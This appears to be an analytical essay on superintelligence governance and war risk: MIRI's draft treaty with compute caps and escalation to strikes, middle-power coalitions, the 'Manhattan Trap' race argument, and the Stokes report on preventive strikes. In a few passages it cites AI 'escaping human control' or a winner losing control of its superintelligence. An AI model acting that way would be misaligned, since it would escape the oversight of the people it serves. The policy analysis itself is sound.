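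Limits on training work only if the coalition knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay undeclared, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show how members were using the declared chips, and members would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors could not check. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and refuse to sell them to non-members.

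The draft also bans some research, though Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, eventually including home computers. Members would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training of general AI, on more powerful AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Investigators would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would get asylum. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion urges haste for a similar reason, warning that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor its development.

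An Executive Council would run the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would have a technical body under it. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and secure communication channels, then building up to binding limits.

### From a warning to an airstrike

The draft sets out a path from suspicion to force:

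1. A member tells another that it suspects a violation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Members try trade restrictions, visa bans, restrictions on assets and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
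5. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

Members may skip the gentler measures in an emergency. A country that never joined gets no formal chance to explain itself. It cannot buy AI chips from members, and it faces the same sanctions and possible attack. A member may leave with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Other states may still attack it after it leaves if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. A government that doubted the coalition's good intentions might refuse those terms for the same reason the Finns refused to give Stalin the islands.

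The draft also includes rules meant to stop states from abusing the right to attack. An attacker must publicly name the activity it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop attacking. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

These safeguards would bind small countries more than large ones. Any member may decide that the evidence is good enough and attack without a vote. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The same rule would probably let either country block a finding that it had attacked without good reason. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, which would help them detect cheating but would not settle disputes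 over what they had found.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training an AI is not an armed attack. The draft calls its use of force "pre-emptive", but bombing a project that was years from success would be preventive, which is much harder to justify as self-defence.

### What middle powers could do

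Most countries could neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues work out what these "middle powers" could do if no agreement stops the race. They assume that AI will take over AI research, so the country with the best AI will improve it fastest and keep extending its lead. Under these assumptions, the race ends with one superpower dominating the world, with a war that a losing superpower starts while it still can, or with AI escaping human control. Their model rests on assumptions rather than data, and its bleak results depend heavily on the assumption that a lead can only grow.

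A few middle powers have some leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential suppliers to the AI chip industry and could delay a superpower by cutting it off, but Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Other middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them against an AI project would be unconvincing because the punishment would be so extreme and the point at which a project became intolerable would be vague.

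A middle power could instead ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forced it to. If each of these four steps independently had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be only about 24 per cent.

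Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a way to make the last condition more likely. The United States would bind its superintelligence never to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, and in return those countries would co-operate economically and leave American data centres alone. This would solve the commitment problem if the restriction could not be undone. But the United States might refuse for the same reason, since it would have to permanently hand over part of its freedom of action to a machine.

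*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the same team's follow-up to the modelling, proposes that middle powers form a coalition. Its members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict the AI services they bought from them. The coalition would publish a list of forbidden steps in AI research with a penalty for each, rising from export controls to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

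The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. A coalition of only rich countries would struggle to meet the population condition, so the coalition would have to offer something to large, poorer countries that want cheap AI. Its members would also give up access to some of the best AI systems while the superpowers went on using them. The plan therefore depends on enough governments fearing superintelligence before they come to rely on American or Chinese AI. It also depends on moving early, because once a superpower thinks total victory is near, it may accept even complete isolation for a while.

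### Whether an announced threat would prevent war

MIRI presents its draft as a way to avoid fighting. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states that understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project even without a treaty. An agreement would at least tell builders in advance what would provoke an attack. A government might start a project only because it wrongly thought its rivals were bluffing, and a clear warning could reduce this information problem.

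But a bluffing state could sign too, so members would also need to do something costly, such as closing their own largest training projects. In response to the worry that leaders would not be willing to use force, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for sanctions and sabotage, but less convincing for a strike on a nuclear power, because a leader could reasonably give up profits for safety and still refuse to risk losing several cities.

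The low training limits also make the threat of force hard to believe. Under the draft, members assume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Yet a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, which did not endanger humanity. Few people would believe a threat to bomb a country over such a run. A builder could exceed the limit slightly, see that nobody attacked, and go a little further. The draft sets smaller penalties for small breaches and requires any use of force to be proportionate. This makes a needless war less likely, but it leaves builders unsure which breaches would lead to an attack.

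Supporters of announced thresholds disagree about whether that uncertainty is useful. The middle-power coalition would attach a known penalty to every breach so that outsiders could predict the response. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* recommends that France, Britain and other states announce deliberately vague thresholds, backed by steps that begin with economic pressure and sabotage and could end in missile strikes. Vagueness would let a government hold back without losing credibility if the evidence was poor, but it would also let a hopeful builder decide that the threat did not apply to its project. Economic penalties seem better suited to fixed rules, since a mistaken embargo can be lifted, while governments need more room for judgement before they launch a strike.

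A state with other motives could also use rules about force as a pretext. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong warned of "GPU imperialism", and a superpower might well claim to have found an illegal project in a country whose industry it wanted to cripple. Outsiders would struggle to check the claim if the evidence came from secret intelligence. But without an agreement, more openness could make an attack more likely. Amadori and colleagues expect a losing superpower to strike when it can clearly see how far ahead its rival is. Announcing a threat seems most likely to prevent war if builders can also show that they are complying and are left alone when they do.

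### A violator with nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two leading builders, could each answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. The case for striking them therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. As a rough calculation, suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the attack would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points to save more lives on average than it took.

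Now suppose that the project has a 30 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence, that an attack would certainly stop it, and that nobody else would build one later. If a superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the attack would reduce the risk of extinction by 3 points, which would not be enough to justify it unless future generations also counted heavily. Scher and colleagues argue that the same 10 per cent chance is enough to justify a worldwide ban. If a superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the attack would reduce the risk by nearly 30 points. The commenter who warned of "GPU imperialism" thought that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent, and would join the fight against AI if it were above 50 per cent.

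*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* suggests that a missile strike would not necessarily lead to nuclear retaliation, because Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking it. This precedent is encouraging, but a government that believed its survival depended on its AI project might respond very differently to losing that project.

Governments would do better to avoid ever facing this choice. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, or that both countries could move important equipment to third countries, where others could seize it if either country left the agreement. They left these options out of the draft in favour of milder deterrents. Yet a working switch would let one nuclear power stop another's project without bombing its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if deterrence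 failed and no such switch existed, leaders might have to weigh the danger of the secret project against that of abandoning the agreement and joining the race.

### A violator that does not believe in the danger

If every government believed that superintelligence would kill its own people, none would want to build it, and there would be little need for airstrikes. Scher and colleagues, like the book's authors, therefore expect persuasion to be enough to stop most governments. They want force available against any that remain unconvinced, and they think few would once leaders understood the risk.

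The threat of force can deter a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous, because that government may still fear losing its data centres. It works only if the government expects to lose more from an attack than it would gain from the technology. A sceptical government might expect the gains to be enormous, and might see the ban as an attempt by today's powers to keep it weak. Its people would regard an attack as unprovoked aggression, and even a successful strike could convince them that they needed the technology for protection.

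This disagreement differs from ordinary disputes over strength or resolve because both sides would gain from learning who was right. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the sceptic would want to know. Shared safety tests and open research could narrow the disagreement, but perhaps not in time, because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell how dangerous a system was before training it. A sceptical government might also accept that superintelligence was dangerous in general but trust its own engineers to control it, and tests on today's models would be unlikely to settle whether they could.

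### State force and private violence

Some readers took the TIME article as encouragement for violence of any kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reject private attacks on AI companies, and their case for enforcement does not support such attacks. Under a treaty, a government would know the rules beforehand and could avoid attack by following them. A state that attacked would have to justify itself publicly and stop once the project had ended. None of these conditions applies when someone shoots a researcher. The killing also would not stop the work, because other laboratories would continue it, whereas a ban is meant to stop all of them at once.

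In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended this distinction, writing that support for "international treaties with teeth" did not excuse other extreme acts. Another replied that Yudkowsky had gone well beyond that, because he would attack countries that had never signed. The objection is serious because a non-member, unlike a member that breaks the rules, never agreed to them and has no vote on where the limits lie. Supporters of the ban can answer that a superintelligence built in one country would threaten people everywhere who had not consented to it either. That answer is only as strong as the evidence that the project would endanger them, and under the draft, the state that wants to attack is the first to judge that evidence.

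## The argument that rival builders will go to war

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres so that nobody would build superintelligence. A government could also order such a strike because it wanted superintelligence for itself and feared that a rival would get it first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this fear its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. His answer depended mainly on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In past races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up usually finished a few months to a few years behind the winner. If the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks, the first project would probably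 finish before the second had started, whereas if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

### How a small lead could grow

AI could improve quickly because AI systems can help build their successors. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, and the same loop could speed up chip design and production. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on may be an early stage of this loop. They cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

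The value of a head start depends on this pace. Suppose that a technology's power doubles every d months and that a follower traces the leader's path t months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(t/d).

With a six-month lead, the factor is 1.02 if power doubles every twenty years, 1.4 if it doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month.

If progress is steady, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. In a self-reinforcing advance, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4 after a year, 2 after eighteen months and almost 9 after a little over 23 months. The gap grows even though the follower is improving exactly as the leader did six months earlier.

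Real growth would run into limits, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they add to military power. Delaney suggests three ways a superintelligence might still make its owner dominant. The owner's economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, or the superintelligence might invent wonder weapons or find a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Rivals would probably have the most time to respond to economic growth and the least to respond to a sudden ability to prevent nuclear retaliation.

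Writers had similar fears about other technologies before Bostrom's book. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing could upset the nuclear balance, because machines that copied themselves could let a state quickly build a huge arsenal. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) raised a similar concern about brain emulation. Employers could copy emulated workers freely, so the economy might double every few weeks or less. A country that allowed this while others banned it could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else.

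Shulman also thought that emulation might make some societies less afraid of war. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who value their own lives would refuse to strike, but a population of copies devoted to a shared goal might do it, because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and restore its dead from saved files. Since copying would make war less damaging to such a society, there would be fewer deals that both sides preferred to fighting. But copying could also make deals easier to keep. Two distrustful states could set up joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, and regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they could not take military secrets home.

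Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg later concluded that emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects gradual. Like Bostrom, they thought much of the danger came from how fast the change would be.

### The Manhattan Trap

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing because the lead could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he predicted that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States and its allies to build it well before China. He thought a comfortable lead would leave time for safety, while a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution.

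Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that this reasoning defeats itself. They accepted its assumptions and asked what a rival who also accepted them would do.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, AI's abilities would have to increase suddenly, since otherwise other states could keep up or intervene, and superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The case also assumes that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival. If China's leaders did not fit this description, the United States would have less reason to fear that they would race.

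Chinese leaders who shared both assumptions would see an American project as a threat to their state's existence. Their nuclear weapons would protect them only until the project succeeded, so they would have to stop it before then. An all-out nuclear war could be as bad for them as losing the race. But they could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that American leaders would accept a limited war rather than risk their own cities. American leaders could reason the same way about a Chinese project.

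Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and they doubt all of them. First, its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. Second, the country might hide its progress, but a project this large would be visible in its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activity. Third, its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Having that time was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a lead.

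Spying makes the leader's position even harder. If foreign agents can steal its models, its spending helps its rivals keep pace. If they can't, the rivals have more reason to attack. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligence would bring dominance. It does not show that war is likely, because Katzke and Futerman assume both premises without defending them. They are also too quick to dismiss the case in which a rival has not yet noticed how important AGI is. Aschenbrenner expected China to become competitive once its leaders recognised this, so a state might race in the hope of finishing before then. But a crash programme by the American government would probably alert China's leaders.

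Even if no war broke out, the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or the few people in charge of it might use it to overthrow the winner's own democracy.

A government might accept these risks if it thought holding back was worse. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. But this comparison leaves out the risk of war. Suppose a war would be just as bad, and that building carried a 15 per cent risk of one while holding back carried none. The total risk of building would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24 per cent, and the government should hold back. The two options would be equally risky if building carried a war risk of about 11 per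 cent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even a very suspicious government should choose it.

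This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, p would have to be above one half, and if it were more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believed in the decisive advantage but not in the danger of losing control would assign a high value. Warnings about losing control therefore matter for peace between builders, even though the builders are not fighting about safety.

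### The trailing state attacks

In the most discussed route to war, described in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state attacks because it is losing the race. This is a commitment problem, since the leader cannot credibly promise to spare a rival that it will soon be able to dominate. Proponents of MAIM expect states to act on this fear of being dominated. Delaney summarises their forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writing that great powers will launch cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres, or even physical attacks on the computing and energy infrastructure behind them.

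Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players do not risk their own cities, but it does suggest that people who are about to lose readily think of attacking.

Rendall and colleagues take preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. A reader of Delaney's earlier essay similarly predicted that other governments would see even a superintelligence mostly as a benign commercial product, with military uses that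 developed slowly, as those of computers did.

On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves at an explosive rate.

Doubts like these keep the peace only if a government can afford to wait. Suppose that a trailing government puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the expected harm of a war at 20. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, and it is sure that an attack would stop the project. Attacking now costs 20. The government could instead wait for proof and attack only if the danger turned out to be real, but with probability m the proof would come too late. Waiting then costs

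0.3 × [100m + 20(1 − m)].

The expected loss from waiting is 18 if m is 0.5, so the government waits, but about 25 if m is 0.8, so it attacks without proof. A breakthrough that gave months of warning would therefore be safer than one that gave none, even if both led to the same technology. Scepticism also makes an attack less likely, because a government that put the chance of domination below 20 per cent would wait even if it expected no warning.

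### The leader attacks to stay ahead

A leader has little reason to attack while its lead is growing, because waiting makes it stronger. It is tempted to attack when it expects the lead to shrink, because rivals may steal the technology or catch up as progress slows. It cannot rely on their promises not to use their new strength against it. This is the same commitment problem as before, except that the state that fears decline is now the leader.

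Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

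Threats might be enough if the American advantage was obvious, since a government that knows it will lose usually does better to concede. But an ultimatum could lead to war through an information problem, because Chinese leaders might doubt an advantage they had never seen in use, and the United States could hardly prove it without attacking or revealing how it worked. Chinese leaders might also believe the threat and still fight, if the terms would leave China defenceless and nothing would hold later American governments to those terms.

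A trailing state also has more reason to attack first if it fears what the leading state might do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think language like this gives Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to worry about their security.

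### A crisis over Taiwan spreads

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The chip factories make a compromise harder because whoever controls them becomes stronger and can demand more later. This is the same commitment problem that led Finland to refuse Stalin the islands. War could start without an attack on anyone's AI project, because a China that was losing the race might see a blockade of Taiwan as a less dangerous way to slow the United States than bombing data centres on American soil.

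China's willingness to do this would depend partly on how much it gained from the factories. A complete ban on selling China advanced chips would slow its AI development but also leave it with less to lose if production stopped. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Such sales give Beijing a stake in keeping the factories open, but they also help China catch up, which could alarm Washington. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

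Once a crisis had begun, military AI could make it harder to stop. The danger here is pre-emption, whatever either side expects the balance of power to be in ten years. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide. Each side might fear that the other's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon doubts that AI could overcome the available countermeasures, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. A weaker state might let a machine decide whether to retaliate, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they will not do this, but it is less clear that all of them would keep to such a rule.

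The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so a war there would not in itself confirm the argument. AI would be a cause only if Taiwan's chip factories, or fear of AI weapons, had changed somebody's decision about whether to fight.

### Both sides expect to win

War can also start because of an information problem, when both states are confident of winning. If each puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, the estimates add up to 140 per cent. No deal will satisfy both unless their combined losses from fighting would exceed 40 per cent of the prize's value.

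Military AI could easily produce a mismatch like this. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Its leaders would be counting on forces that might not work, and the rival could not warn them without letting them repair the damage, the same difficulty Japan had in 1904. In a crisis, leaders would also have to make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of which might be propaganda from a third country that wanted a war.

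AI might also correct such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to emotion and wishful thinking. But these systems would still learn partly from human data, including its biases, and adversaries can manipulate today's models. Governments with excellent AI advisers would also still hide information from each other.

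Katzke and Futerman observe that a government that expects to reach superintelligence first has a reason to wait. A government that expects to win a war has less reason to compromise, so the most dangerous government would be one that expected to lose the race but win a war.

### The Stokes report and the bombing headlines

In August 2026 a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published a study of these choices by Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases:

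1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

A trailing state would have the strongest motive for a preventive attack in the second phase, when it could still stop the leader from reaching AGI. Later it would have to rely on theft, sabotage or its own research. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A government might then attack a project that was still years from success, or one that had already succeeded.

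Stokes is less convinced than Aschenbrenner that the winner would dominate. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence more efficiently than it could gain them by other means, and he thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. That weakens the case for a preventive attack. It is weaker still because Stokes is writing about AGI, whereas Katzke and Futerman's argument is about superintelligence. They think a state might benefit from AGI mainly as it spread through the economy, which would not require being first. A government that bombed a rival to stop AGI would risk nuclear war over a technology that might never have given the rival a decisive lead.

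It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. Stokes finds that Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, but that AGI does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, which is similar to Hanson's warning about talk of total war. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI comes closer. Both views could be right, since American fear of a race could help to start one.

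None of Stokes's nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. He also wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI, track progress towards AGI, prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and open diplomatic channels with China about AI. He thought the prospects for such diplomacy had improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

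Some headlines turned the exercise into a call for war. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that demand to Stokes, and WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), German for "crazy proposal", announced that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was more accurate. Stokes wanted the government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China had achieved it. He said that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence would justify strikes, and would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons. But he also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, a warning that the French site Developpez.com quoted at the start of *Un ancien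 responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres over what they might do in future. An exercise need not lead to a strike, and it might persuade officials that an attack would achieve little or would quickly get out of hand. But China's leaders can't see what American officials conclude in private, only that a former White House official has discussed preventive strikes in public. The Chinese portal China.com headlined its story *鲁莽至极*, meaning "reckless in the extreme", and presented the strikes as the think tank's proposal.

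According to SETN, a Taiwanese news site, the former state-media editor Hu Xijin replied that China would respond to an attack on its data centres by firing missiles at the American mainland as well as targets in the Asia-Pacific. Hu has no authority over China's missiles, and he has a reason to make China sound resolute. Still, the case for a limited attack depends on the hope that the victim would limit its response too, and Hu was warning Americans not to expect that.

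## The argument that nuclear-armed rivals will hold back

Hu Xijin's threat that China would answer a strike on its data centres with missiles is also the plainest reason to expect peace, because the United States and China can destroy each other's cities and both governments know it. Karl Mueller, writing in RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, observes that the race can cause a war only if AI gives some government a motive to use force and that government then decides that force is a good idea despite the likely response. Katzke and Futerman wrote mostly about the motive. Sceptics think the motive is weaker than it looks and that governments will rarely act on it.

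### What would tempt a state to attack early

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when a state might attack to stop a shift in power. Burdette and Demelash ask how AGI would affect international politics if progress continued, leaving aside whether it is technically close. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from a later version of their study.

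| Variable | What would raise the pressure to attack |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good |
| How well an attack would work | AGI development depends on a few vulnerable data centres |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a wider war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands |

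The first variable depends heavily on pace, because a trailing state that still hopes to catch up has less reason to fight. The second and third depend partly on the builder, which can spread its work over many hardened data centres so that no single strike would stop it. The fourth depends on politics as much as technology, since a state that trusts its rival to leave it alone has little reason to launch a preventive attack.

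A simple inequality shows how the variables interact. Let L be the loss a state would suffer if its rival exploited a lead in AGI, h the chance that the rival would do so, e the fraction of the danger that an attack would remove, and c the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile only if

e × h × L > c.

Suppose L is 100 and h is 0.5. A missile strike that removed half the danger would be worth 25, so a government that expected to lose 40 by launching it would hold back. A cyberattack that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth 5, so a government that expected to lose 3 by launching it would go ahead. Because e and h cannot exceed 1, no attack brings a net gain if c is at least as large as L. This applies to leaders who expect a strike to end in general nuclear war and think such a war would be at least as bad for their country as the rival's AI.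 According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that they could use force without starting such a war.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. This ranking makes sense if seeing AGI work changes what leaders are willing to do. A state that already had AGI would not have to rely on a forecast of what it could do, and its new weapons might reduce the losses it would suffer in an attack. A trailing state would have to attack a stronger rival over an advantage that nobody had yet demonstrated.

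Their May 2025 working paper dealt with "preventive war". The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which RAND had published by October 2025, deals with "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". The overall judgment is still that war is unlikely, but the comparison between preserving and preventing a monopoly now covers attacks in general. Mueller uses "preventive attack" in a similarly broad sense that includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The new wording matters because a low probability of war does not imply a low probability of attack, as the example of the cheap cyberattack shows.

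### Fearon on the nuclear revolution

Retaliation can deter an attack only while the victim is able to retaliate. James Fearon considers whether AI could take that ability away in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the RAND volume. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and thinks none of it is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear attack.

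Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics more because a state could use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because they were so destructive. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before 1945 it would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from invasion. Now its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure, and the United States has been unable to end North Korea's weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads. If AGI made one country many times richer, it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

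He compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the issue, and it will usually care more about its own survival than its rival cares about conquering it.

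A state could escape this situation only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers in the air and weapons hidden underground at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 60 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one survives.

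The defender could make the task harder by adding decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not follow them.

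Missile defence faces even greater obstacles. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably. A state can also deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Russia, apparently worried in part by American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. A desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

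Fearon responds similarly to the fear of a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. Governments already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. For messages that must go by radio, they could combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. An attacker who got in would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, and so would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government.

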